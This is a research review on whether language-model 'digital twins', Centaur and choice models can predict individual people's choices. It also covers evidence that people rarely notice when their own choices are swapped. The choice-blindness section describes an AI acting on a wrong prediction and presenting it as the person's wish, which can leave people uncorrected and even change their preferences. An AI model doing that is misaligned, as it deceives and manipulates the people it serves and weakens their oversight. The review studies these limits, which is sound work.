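Everything the researchers knew about a person raised the accuracy score by 0.014, and nearly all of that gain came from the demographic facts. The difference between full and demographic personas was not statistically significant. The correlation tells a somewhat better story, since it rose from 0.145 to 0.197. (The prompt without a persona scores above zero because participants saw different versions of some questions, and the model reacted to the differences.)

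Peng and colleagues compare the correlation of 0.197 to the one between people's height and their intelligence. If answers follow a bell curve, an AI whose predictions have this correlation with people's answers would correctly guess which of two random people gives the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. With a correlation of 0.61, which people's own earlier answers reached in Twin-2K-500, it would be right about 71% of the time. Other tests also found weak correlations. Ahn and colleagues cite one with a median of 0.028 and another with averages between 0.08 and 0.29, depending on the persona.

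The twins did better on some of the 164 outcomes than the averages suggest. For a question about how much people felt a lack of control, the full persona raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but the accuracy score only from 0.892 to 0.907. The twins got better at telling who felt less in control than others, but their predicted ratings were still about as far off as before. Correlations were generally higher for questions about personality, cognitive skills and technology, and lower for political questions. They were also lower for questions where one answer looks more respectable than the others, and the twins tended to give the respectable answer to those questions.

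GPT-5, DeepSeek and several Gemini models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did no better than GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232. Centaur, a language model trained on laboratory experiments, did worse. Shortening the persona to a summary a tenth as long made little difference.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. Park and colleagues later checked for most of them in their own twins, which used different personas, a newer model and different questions. Some of the patterns largely disappeared, but one did not.

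*Insufficient individuation* means that twins resemble one another, and the language model without a persona, too much. Their answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, a twin's answers differed by 0.175 on average from those of the same model without a persona, and by 0.252 from the person's. Some of the distance from the person would remain however good the twin was, because people's own answers in Twin-2K-500 differed by about 0.18 between two occasions. Still, the contrast with Park's twins is large. Given only demographic facts, Park's twins agreed with a persona-free model on 75% of questions and with the person on 61%. Given interviews and surveys, they agreed with the persona-free model on 64% and with the person on 73%, and the spread of their answers rose from 70% of the human spread to 87%.

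The second distortion is *stereotyping*. In the Columbia study, twins given a full persona differed from twins given only demographic facts by 0.132, much less than they differed from the people they copied. Hundreds of answers about someone's personality and habits therefore changed the predictions only a little from those based on age, sex, income and party alone. Park and colleagues found the opposite for their most detailed twins, which agreed with the person more often than with the demographic prediction, but only by 3.6 percentage points.

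*Representation bias* means that twins copy some groups better than others. In the Columbia study, they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes, moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. The most likely cause is that the training text contains more from some groups than from others. The accuracy score may add to the effect, because it is higher for predictions near the average and moderates may give more average answers. Groups also differ in how consistently they answer. In Park's study, people's own consistency differed by 3.5 points across levels of education and 3.9 across incomes, while the accuracy of the twins built from the richest data differed by only 2.7 and 2.6 points.

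Peng and colleagues found that the twins expressed some attitudes more strongly than their human counterparts, and grouped these as *ideological biases*. Twins were more likely to say that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. They were also more accepting of algorithms in hiring and found targeted advertising less intrusive. Yet they rated ideas lower when the ideas came from humans. Park and colleagues looked for a liberal or conservative lean and found almost none, but they did not test attitudes to technology. An AI that consulted twins like Columbia's about whether people would accept automated decisions would get overly favourable answers.

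The last distortion, *hyper-rationality*, is the one that richer personas have not reduced. Twins in the Columbia study answered factual questions almost perfectly where people made mistakes. They also failed to reproduce people's well-known tendencies to favour an option shown beside a slightly worse version of it and to favour whichever option lies in the middle. People also usually stay with a preselected option. The twins did so in a classic version of the experiment but not in a new one, which suggests that the classic version was in the model's training data and the twins were repeating the known result. In Park's study, hyper-rationality appeared in the economic games, where the twins' choices were closer than people's to the ones that maximise earnings. Neither interviews nor surveys reduced it, and further training only replaced it with the opposite error, in which the twins contributed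 too much.

Park and colleagues also measured how strongly twins react to an experimental change, such as learning that someone caused harm on purpose. Twins given demographic facts exaggerated the effects by a factor of 8.2 (the median of five experiments). Twins given the most information still exaggerated them by a factor of 4.9, but they ranked the five effects almost correctly by size. A designer could therefore put some trust in such a twin's ranking of effects, but very little in its estimates of their size.

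### Why the same twins can look good and bad

Toubia's team and Peng's team used twins of the same people and reached opposite conclusions. Ahn and colleagues traced the disagreement to the scoring. They reanalysed four public data sets and compared each set of twins with the item mean, which is the other participants' average answer to each question. Of the 52 empirical papers they reviewed on simulated respondents, only six compared predictions with each participant's answers over several questions, and none of those six reported a comparison with the item mean.

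| Data set and language model | Twins' accuracy | Item mean's accuracy | Variance in deviations that the twins explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia study, GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500, GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| A 2016 US election survey, GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| 40 social-science studies, a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The item mean was more accurate than the twins in every data set, though the accuracy measures differ, so results can only be compared within a row. In Twin-2K-500, the item mean reached 92.6% of people's retest accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The encouraging result of Toubia and colleagues was therefore slightly worse than what a designer could get by ignoring differences between individuals. Peng's correlations revealed this weakness because they give no credit for predicting the item mean.

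The twins still have a small but real ability to predict individuals. Ahn and colleagues shuffled the Columbia predictions so that each participant was matched with someone else's. In 10,000 shuffles, the predictions never explained more than 0.036% of the variance, compared with 4.4% when participants were matched with their own twins' predictions.

The twins also recovered much less than a predictor could. About 61% of the variance in people's deviations from the item mean in Twin-2K-500 was stable, and most of that stable variance came from individual people's reactions to particular questions. A person's own earlier answer to the same question recovered 58% of this person-by-question signal, while the twins recovered 10%. The twins recovered more, about a third, of the signal in people's general tendency to answer high or low. Predicting the item mean gives a typical error of 26.0 on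 the 100-point scale. The best possible rescaling of the twins' predictions would reduce that error to 25.3, whereas a person's earlier answer, moved towards the average, reduces it to 20.6.

The overall figure was 10%, but the twins recovered about a quarter of the person-by-question signal on the ten questions about people's own support for policies. On the 29 questions outside the policy task, they recovered less than a hundredth, although almost as much signal was available. The personas record party and ideology, which carry a lot of information about policy views but little about most other things. Twins may therefore be accurate only to the extent that the persona contains information relevant to the question.

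That would also help to explain Park's better results. The GSS asks about religion, politics, family and work, which people talk about in a two-hour account of their lives. The survey-based twins also had answers to related survey questions. On GSS questions with ordered options, Park and colleagues report a correlation of 0.64 between the richest twins and the people. This "latent" correlation estimates how closely the attitudes behind the answer categories match, and it is usually higher than a correlation between the answers themselves. Even so, it is far above the Columbia study's average of 0.197, and Park's richest twins beat the most common answer by 13.5 points. An average therefore outperforms the twins that Ahn and colleagues examined, but not all twins. Because the two projects used different models, personas and questions, comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributed.

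Twins may predict poorly because the persona lacks the relevant information or because the language model fails to use it. Ahn and colleagues found some evidence for both. They fitted a ridge regression, an ordinary statistical model, to the same records and let it learn from other participants' answers to each question. It explained 9.0% of the variance in deviations in the Columbia data and 15.4% in Twin-2K-500, two to three times as much as the twins did. The records therefore contain information that the language model did not use. But even 15.4% is only a quarter of the stable share, so either the records lack most of the relevant information or the regression could not extract it.

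### What twins offer that an average does not

The item mean and the ridge regression both require people's survey answers to the question being predicted. An AI weighing a new action often faces a question nobody has answered, so it can't use either method in place of the twin.

Peng and colleagues measured this advantage by training XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, on the same personas plus some participants' actual answers to the new question. They added participants until XGBoost matched the twins, which had used none of these answers. This took about 180 participants for the correlation across people and about 75 for the accuracy score. Park's study had a result even more favourable to the twins. Decision trees trained on about 840 other participants matched 72.6% of GSS answers, while the twins built from the richest data matched 72.8% without any of those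 participants' answers.

The XGBoost comparison also indicates that room for improvement with such personas is limited, since XGBoost's correlation stayed below 0.29 even after training on 650 participants. Peng and colleagues conclude that the personas have limited power to predict these outcomes, despite the decades of research behind their questionnaires, and that researchers may need new measures.

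Personas also clearly help models rank people by their likely answers, even where they hardly change the accuracy score. In the Columbia data, with the randomness setting at zero, the explained variance rose from 0.1% without a persona to 2.2% with demographic facts and 4.4% with the full record. That may be useful for a quick first guess at who is likelier to object to something, but it is a poor basis for acting on one person's behalf without asking them.

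### Attempts to build better twins

Fine-tuning, which means training the language model further on examples of human answers, has had mixed results. Peng's team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the participants' Twin-2K-500 answers and tested it on the new studies. According to Ahn and colleagues, the spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But the person-by-question signal it recovered fell from 4.3 points of variance to 1.7, and its average predictions moved further from the true averages. The twins differed from one another about as much as people do, but their differences mostly didn't match those between the people they copied. The signal fell even more for GPT-4.1-mini, from 5.7 points to 0.5, after light training on 500 personas.

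Park and colleagues got the opposite result. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a model whose weights are public, on interviews, surveys and other participants' answers to the test questions. Its accuracy on the GSS rose from 69.0% to 75.2%, above the 72.8% of the much larger Claude Opus 5.5. The same training with only demographic facts gave 62.2%, so the model was using the personas, not just learning which answers are popular.

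The difference may depend on whether the training covers the questions the twin will be asked. In the data that Ahn and colleagues examined, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the variance in deviations on the 170 studies in its training set, but 0.7% on 40 studies outside it. An untuned GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% on those 40. On this evidence, fine-tuning is useful when an AI asks the same questions about many people, but does little when the situations keep changing.

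Interviews have not guaranteed accurate predictions on unfamiliar questions either. For *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, presented at the human-computer interaction conference CHI, Wang and Siu (2026) interviewed office professionals in depth about how they work, built an agent for each, and had both the people and the agents evaluate ideas for new AI products. The agents approximated the overall distribution of responses but failed to replicate those of individuals. The interviews covered the work the products were meant for, so the failure was not obviously due to irrelevant interview material. Predicting how someone will react to a thing they have never seen may be harder than predicting their views on religion or government, and it is closer to what an AI planning new actions would need.

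Another approach improves the description given to the simulator rather than the simulator itself. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, did this for people chatting with AI assistants. A small model reads a real conversation and describes what the user wanted and how the user tends to behave. A simulator then plays that user in a new conversation with an assistant. A third model compares the two conversations and lists what the description missed, for instance that this user reveals requirements bit by bit. The small model revises the description accordingly and trains on the revision, so that it learns to write better descriptions at the first attempt.

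After this training, the simulated users scored 4.95 out of 10 for fidelity, up from 3.41. They scored 3.90 when the descriptions came from GPT-5.5, a far larger model without the training. GPT-5.4 mini acted as simulator, assistant and judge in this evaluation, and the researchers checked its judgements against human preferences.

Most of these tests used the simulator to reproduce the same conversation that the description came from, which is an easy test. The researchers therefore also took 147 people with at least two conversations each and used a description of a person's behaviour in one conversation to simulate them in another, on a different task. This worked modestly better than using a description of a stranger, but much worse than using a description from the target conversation.

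They also gave GPT-5.4 mini one conversation and asked it to pick which of four others was by the same person. It succeeded 44% of the time with the full text and 51% with the learned descriptions, where chance would give 25%. The descriptions therefore capture something lasting about how a person talks to an assistant, which is not the same as what that person would choose or approve. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that the same ability could help someone link a user's supposedly anonymous conversations.

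## Models trained on laboratory experiments

Digital twins were weakest at predicting choices with money at stake, perhaps because language models learn mostly from what people write. Psychologists have decades of records of each choice people made in experiments, and a model trained on those records might learn behaviour more directly. Centaur, the best-known attempt, did poorly as a base for digital twins, but it predicts choices in laboratory tasks better than most of psychologists' specialised models. Its critics argue that it works nothing like a human mind, and whether they are right matters for an AI that plans new actions.

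### How Centaur learns from people's choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the model Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, July 2025). They gathered the records of 160 experiments, in which 60,092 participants made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote each participant's session as text. One transcript begins with instructions for a game with two slot machines, then records that the participant pressed C and lost 8 points, pressed B and got nothing, and pressed B again and won a point. The collection, called Psych-101, also covers memory, planning, sorting things into categories and choosing between lotteries.

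The team started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained it to predict the participants' key presses. At each choice, the model receives the transcript up to that point and assigns a probability to each possible response. Only errors on human responses counted in training, so the model was not trained to write the instructions. The team left Llama's original parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

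Centaur models individual people only in a narrow sense. Psych-101 largely leaves out participants' ages, personalities and circumstances, so Centaur can tell people apart only by their earlier choices in the same session. It may detect that someone keeps taking risks in a card game, but it has no record of that person in a different experiment. Psych-101's participants come mainly from Western, educated populations in rich democracies.

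### Tests on new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues scored the models by negative log-likelihood:

score = −(1/T) Σₜ ln pₜ

Here T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the option the person chose on choice t. Lower scores are better. Giving each of two options 50% scores 0.69, and always giving 90% to the option the person chose scores 0.11.

For each experiment, the team trained Centaur on data from 90% of the participants and tested it on the rest. They compared it with unmodified Llama and with 14 specialised models, most of them psychological theories of one kind of task. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. The team then tested Centaur on tasks that differed more from its training data. In one, participants played a familiar planning game with a story about magic carpets instead of the usual one about spaceships. Another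 offered three options, while the most similar training experiment offered two. A third used problems based on the American law school admission test to study logical reasoning, which none of the experiments in Psych-101 cover.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar game, new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
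| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none available |

Scores are comparable only within a row, since the number of possible responses varies. A model would score 0.44 if it assigned a 64% probability to the person's actual choice every time, and 0.56 if it assigned 57%. Centaur's advantage on new participants is therefore clear but moderate. It also did better than Llama in five of six further tests, which included moral dilemmas and economic games. In the sixth, a long sequence of linked decisions, the difference could have been due to chance.

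The comparison gave Centaur an advantage over the specialised models. Psychologists normally fit such a model to each participant, but here each model used a single set of parameters for everybody, while Centaur could adjust to a participant by reading their earlier choices. For two experiments, Binz and colleagues also had Centaur predict each response without the earlier ones. Centaur then only matched the specialised models and reached about half of the estimated ceiling on prediction, which it had exceeded when given the earlier choices. It could exceed the ceiling because the estimate did not account for the information in a person's recent choices.

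Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives Centaur's accuracy as up to 64% "across a series of psychological experiments". That figure comes from one social prediction game, and its match with the 64% calculated above is a coincidence. Participants guessed what another player, either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had similar statistics, would do in four economic games. Centaur took the participant's role and guessed correctly 64% of the time about people and 35% of the time about the artificial agent. The 64% therefore does not measure how often Centaur correctly predicts a participant's choice. Human participants had shown the same pattern, so Binz and colleagues counted the result as evidence that Centaur behaves like a person.

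### Removing the task from the prompt

A model can predict choices fairly well without any information about the options. Suppose a participant repeats their previous choice on 80% of trials. A model that always gives repetition an 80% chance will score 0.50, which is better than the specialised models' average of 0.56.

Xie and Zhu's *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of Centaur's advantage to patterns of this sort. Centaur still outperformed specialised models on some tasks when Xie and Zhu removed the task description, but it fell behind on other tasks when they removed the record of earlier choices.

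Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, a study in the January 2026 edition of *National Science Open*, altered the prompts more drastically. They used the four tasks on which Centaur had done best. In one of them, participants see trees with different amounts of leaves and branches and learn which kinds grow best in each of two gardens. Liu and Ding made three versions of each prompt:

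- They deleted the instructions but kept the record of trees, key presses and points.
- They deleted everything except the key presses.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J at every choice, whatever else the prompt contained.

Centaur still outperformed the specialised models on all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced. Its predictions followed the participants' real choices even when it was instructed to produce J. When given only the key presses, it still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. Liu and Ding infer that Centaur doesn't truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether people tend to repeat or alternate their responses.

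The order to output J is a weaker test than it looks, because Centaur is trained to predict what the participant in the transcript does next. If that participant has already pressed both keys many times despite the order, the best prediction is that they will keep ignoring it. The version with only key presses is more informative, but it also reflects badly on the specialised models, which performed worse than Centaur even though they had the details of the task.

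Liu and Ding describe the problem as possible overfitting, which Live Science explains as memorising patterns in the training data. Centaur cannot simply have memorised individual people's choices, because it also predicts the choices of participants who were not in that data. It may well have learned habits of responding that many people share. It also makes some use of the task, since its predictions were significantly better with the original prompt than with any altered one. Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who worked on neither study, told Live Science that four tasks could not refute the whole approach but that the result was enough to "shift the burden of proof". Centaur's developers did not respond to Live Science's questions before it published its article.

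### Predicting a choice and producing one

In these tests, Centaur received the person's real choices up to the one it had to predict. An AI considering a new action has no such record, because the person has not yet reacted. To forecast several steps of someone's behaviour, it has to feed the model's own predictions back in as though the person had made those choices.

*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a model on how well it predicts people's choices with testing how it behaves when it does the task itself. In one task, a player chooses repeatedly between two slot machines. The first pays out 80% of the time and the second 20%, until the probabilities swap without warning after 50 trials. People usually switch machines several trials later. A model that always predicts that the player will repeat their last choice will be wrong mainly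 around the time they switch, so it may score reasonably well. But if the model plays the game itself, it tends to stay with the first machine indefinitely.

Centaur showed a milder form of this failure. It predicted choices in the game better than Llama did, but when it played for itself its switch was weaker. In some runs it never switched at all, and in others it seemed to choose at random. Llama's own play looked more like that of the learner that had produced the test data. (That learner was a simple equation for learning from rewards, which switches as people do, and not a group of human participants.)

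Another task gives people either one free choice or six. With six, people explore more at the start because they can use what they learn in later choices. Centaur predicted human choices about as well as a specialised model, but when it played the task itself, it neither showed this effect nor improved over successive choices as people do. Binz and colleagues had reported success on the same task, where Centaur averaged 54.1 points and people averaged 52.8. Both findings can hold because a model can score about as well as people while choosing differently.

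The third task, the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, was not in Centaur's training data. Participants must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards, such as by colour or shape, and then adapt when the rule changes without warning. A specialised model beat Centaur both at predicting people's choices and at producing human-like ones. Centaur kept using old rules and stopped using correct ones far more often than people do.

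Other critics report that Centaur lacks some human limits. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, the psychologist Jeffery Bowers and his colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. O'Grady (2025), in a news story for *Science*, reports complaints that Centaur recalls more digits and responds faster than people can. *Centaur: A model without a theory* attributes such behaviour to the model's lack of the most basic constraints on human thinking. A language model can access its whole prompt at once, whereas a person trying to remember a string of digits soon forgets some of them.

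Brain scans also provide some evidence in Centaur's favour. When 94 people did a planning task in a scanner, Centaur's internal activity predicted their brain activity better than Llama's did, although it had not been trained to do so. Training on choices may have made the model's processing more like a brain's. However, its predictions were best for the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, and the participants were pressing keys with their right hands. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur may have achieved that result because it is good at predicting choices.

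*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) tests another use of Centaur. AI agents designed experiments, Centaur simulated 25 participants for each, and the agents used the results to develop theories of choice. The study then tested these theories on ten experiments with people and reports that such theories can generalise to humans. Simulated participants may therefore help to find general patterns of behaviour even if they do not reliably imitate any one person.

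### Equations with a meaning for each parameter

Choice equations are an older way to predict decisions like these. The traditional benchmark is expected value, which multiplies each possible payoff by its probability and adds up the results. Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, changes both ingredients to fit what people do:

V = Σᵢ w(pᵢ) v(xᵢ)

The function v converts a gain or loss x into a subjective value, and it usually makes a loss count for more than an equal gain. The function w converts a probability p into its weight in the decision, giving small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Together, the two functions explain a pattern that expected value cannot. People tend to take risks for a small chance of a gain, as when they buy lottery tickets, but avoid a small chance of a loss, as when they buy insurance. The pattern reverses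 at moderate or large probabilities, where people prefer a safe gain but gamble to escape a likely loss.

Each parameter describes something about the person. Take a gamble with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $60, and leave out every part of the theory except the extra weight on losses, λ. The gamble is then worth 50 − 30λ. For someone with λ = 1.5 this is +5, and for someone with λ = 2 it is −10. Another equation can turn the values into probabilities of accepting:

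P(accept) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.1V))

The first person accepts 62% of the time and the second 27%. A researcher can estimate λ from each person's earlier choices and use it to predict how that person will respond to a new gamble. If the equation is wrong, the researcher can also find out which part fails.

Estimates for individuals need many choices from each person, and they may not carry over from one area of life to another. A model's equation can also be wrong even when its parameters are meaningful. In Centaur's test with three options, the specialised model used parameters from a similar task with two. After this small change in the task, the interpretable model was only slightly better than guessing, scoring 0.98 compared with 1.10 for guessing (lower is better).

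Large data sets can help researchers find better equations. Peterson and colleagues collected choices13k, which covers 13,006 problems that each ask people to choose between gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each. Relatively simple machine-learning models captured the results, and one of Peterson's models can mix different ways of weighting probabilities. But the data set records the proportion of answers that favoured each gamble, so it shows the average response to a problem but not how individuals differ.

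Binz and colleagues used Centaur to improve an explicit model of individual choices. Participants chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, whose reliability ranged from 90% down to 60%. The researchers asked DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons before answering, to explain the choices. It proposed that people count positive ratings and follow the best expert only to break a tie. This rule fitted better than the established theories but much worse than Centaur. The researchers then examined choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule did not, and saw that people sometimes followed a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a mixture:

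value = σ × (score that favours the best experts) + (1 − σ) × (number of positive ratings)

Suppose the best and worst experts like product A, while everyone except the best expert likes product B. The score that gives better experts more weight is 1.125 for A and 0.875 for B, but A has only two positive ratings to B's three. A scores higher in the equation for people whose σ is above 0.8, and B scores higher for everyone else. This mixture, a single readable equation with a σ for each participant, fitted the choices about as well as Centaur, a language model with 70 billion parameters. On a measure of misfit where lower is better, the mixture scored 71.7, Centaur 72.5 and the strict rule 181.7. The researchers designed the mixture after looking at some of the choices they scored it on, so it still needs a test on new data.

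### Language models expect people to be rational

General language models can predict that people will choose more rationally than they do. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) gave five models 9,831 problems from choices13k and asked what a human participant would choose. When GPT-4o reasoned in writing before answering, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher expected value, while people's actual choices correlated with that rule at 0.48. The highest correlation between a model's predictions and people's actual choices was 0.64, for GPT-4-Turbo.

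Reasoning did not reliably help. When GPT-4-Turbo answered without reasoning first, its correlation with human choices was slightly lower, at 0.60, but so was its average squared error. These immediate answers fitted an odd mixture of predictions that people would use probabilities correctly and predictions that took no account of the probabilities. Giving the imaginary participant a demographic profile did not change the overall result. GPT-4o's answers came closer to human choices when the researchers asked it to predict the choices of monkeys instead of people.

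Liu and colleagues suggest that this tendency comes partly from training text, because authors and editors remove mistakes from it. They tested models from 2024, but digital twins running on a 2026 model still chose more like earnings-maximisers than people did in economic games.

People also assume that others choose rationally when they interpret one another. In a second experiment, the models saw which set of objects someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that people drew from the same choices, and both were close to what a rational-choice theory implies. A reviewer who checks whether a model's account of someone "sounds right" may therefore approve a wrong account because the reviewer and the model make the same mistake. For example, a woman might pay $50 to insure against a 1% chance of losing $1,000, an expected loss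 of $10. A model that assumes rationality could conclude that she thinks the loss is much likelier than 1%, when she just hates the thought of it. An AI might then try to reassure her with statistics she already accepts.

### Why the process matters for a new action

Two models can fit a person's past choices equally well and disagree about what the person will do next. Suppose a customer has chosen the morning slot for grocery deliveries in 19 of the last 20 weeks. One model explains this as habit, and another as a preference for the cheapest slot, which has nearly always been the morning one. Both predict another morning delivery next week. An AI is then considering whether to make evenings cheaper than mornings to reduce traffic. If it does, the habit model predicts that the customer will stay with mornings, and the price model predicts that she will switch. The difference between the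 models matters here because of the AI's own action, and their accuracy over the past 20 weeks gives no reason to prefer either one.

However, a model can be useful without copying the mind. Namazova and colleagues point to AlphaFold, which accurately predicts the shapes of proteins without modelling how they fold. They argue that a black-box simulator of people could also be valuable if it produced human-like behaviour across many tasks. But researchers would have no reason to expect a black box to succeed in kinds of situation where they have not tested it. A model of the mental process can give them a reason, if it describes that process correctly and the same process still operates in the new situation.

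The best evidence for either kind of model comes from changes that would lead to different behaviour under rival explanations. In the delivery example, the AI could look at the one week when the customer chose another slot, or change the price briefly and see what she does. Centaur has passed some tests of this kind, such as the new cover story and the third option, but it often failed to adapt when rewards reversed or a sorting rule changed. An AI could reasonably use Centaur to predict someone's next choice in a familiar task, but it has much less reason to trust Centaur's forecast of how that person would adapt to a change the AI made.

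## Situational and social influences that people do not notice

A person's reaction to an option may depend on its position in a row, how many people are watching, or what others have already chosen. An interview or questionnaire can capture such influences only if the person knows about them. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested whether people do. Other experiments measure how strong the influences are, and so how much less accurate a model of a person is when it leaves them out.

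### Explaining one's own choices

In a study reported in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

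In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and later answered quick questions, such as naming a detergent. Some pairs contained hints, such as "ocean" and "moon", which were meant to bring the brand name Tide to mind. The hints raised the share of students who gave the expected answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the word pairs, but they explained their answers in other ways, for instance by saying that their mother used Tide.

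Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people do not observe the causes of their choices but judge which causes would be plausible, much as they would for a stranger. In a third experiment that supports this, students read an extract from a novel with or without a particular passage. Those who read the passage said it had increased the emotional impact, and the others predicted that it would, but it had no detectable effect. If explanations come from shared theories about what is plausible, asking someone why they chose something gives a model little information specific to that person. People will still be right when the real cause is both conspicuous and plausible.

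Nisbett and Wilson admitted that they had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They reported that their own predictions were no better than their participants' explanations. Most of the influences they expected to find had no effect, and many that they expected to have no effect did. A designer who lists the influences on a choice by intuition will probably be no more accurate.

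### Choice blindness

The stocking experiment shows that position affected the group, but not which shoppers it affected, since some would have picked the right-hand pair anyway. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons. Three times with each person, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph instead.

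Participants objected at once in 13% of the 354 trials in which the face they had chosen was swapped for another. Including later reports, they detected at most 26% of the swaps. Giving them unlimited time and very different faces raised immediate detection only to 27%. Many justified the choice they had not made, and some cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Other explanations clearly referred to the original face. Independent raters found the explanations for swapped choices as confident, detailed and emotional as those for real ones. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, presented this "choice blindness" as a way to resume Nisbett and Wilson's work, which was famous but had no active research programme.

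Later experiments suggest that people notice more than they say. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) swapped pictures and measured participants' pupils. Afterwards they told participants about the swaps and asked which ones they remembered. In the first experiment, which used colour photographs, participants correctly identified about 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time. Their pupils also widened when a wrong picture appeared, whether or not they reported it. Ten of the 41 participants never mentioned a swap during the experiment, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, a study of the kind of decision an eyewitness makes, also found a large gap between immediate and eventual detection.

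| What the researchers swapped | Number of swaps | Reported at once | Reported at any point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photographs of faces (Johansson and colleagues) | 354 | 13% | at most 26% |
| Identification decisions (*Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*) | 238 | 19% | 61% |
| Colour photographs on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 328 | 56% | 92% |
| Faces on a screen (Grassi and colleagues) | 184 | 60% | 72% |

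Grassi and colleagues conclude that people notice swaps but hesitate to report them. Their first experiment supports this well. Their second, which used faces as the original study did, supports it less, because participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned. Johansson also told the British Psychological Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. Some people probably do miss swaps, though how many depends heavily on the material and the method.

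Either explanation creates a problem for proposals like Sotala's, in which an AI relies on people to correct its mistakes. If the AI acts on a wrong prediction and presents the result as what the person wanted, the person may not object. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with the kind of comparison companies use to train AI systems on human preferences. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI replies and picked the better one. When the next page showed the rejected reply as their choice and asked for their reasons, they failed to report 91% of the swaps. Wu infers that the preferences used in training depend partly on how researchers elicit them. However, participants made each choice before the swap, so failing to notice the swap does not show that the choice was arbitrary.

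Accepting a choice they did not make can also change what people want. Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and others in which covertly reversing people's answers about politics shifted their voting intentions. An AI could therefore make a wrong prediction about someone come true by telling them it was right.

### What people can report

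People describe their own decisions much more accurately when they report how they weighed the features in front of them. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, had people make 100 choices between pairs of homes, each described by nine attributes such as size and kitchen quality. Participants then reported how much each attribute had counted, and the researchers compared these reports with weights estimated from the choices. For the average participant, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments about homes, and 0.57 in a third about films. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

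Part of this success was easy, because about half the participants in the home experiments used a single attribute and only had to name it. Without them, the correlations were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also showed each person's choices to an observer, who earned more for guessing the weights accurately. Observers did worse than the choosers, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. This contradicts Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain themselves only as an outsider would.

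The accuracy of people's self-reports ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and nothing the researchers measured, including people's own sense of insight, reliably predicted who would be accurate. A designer therefore cannot use these measures to decide whose self-reports to trust.

The two sets of results are consistent if people's ability to report an influence depends on what kind of influence it is. Size and kitchen quality were on the screen and are sensible reasons for choosing a home, whereas position is not a sensible reason for choosing a pair of stockings. Interviews can therefore help to model what someone values in a home, but probably not how much the order of the listings will affect them. That limit may not be fixed, since *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that people may miss some influences only because they are not paying attention to them. It proposes training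 people to attend to their own thinking, then testing whether they begin to report, for example, that familiarity makes them like things more.

### The parole judges

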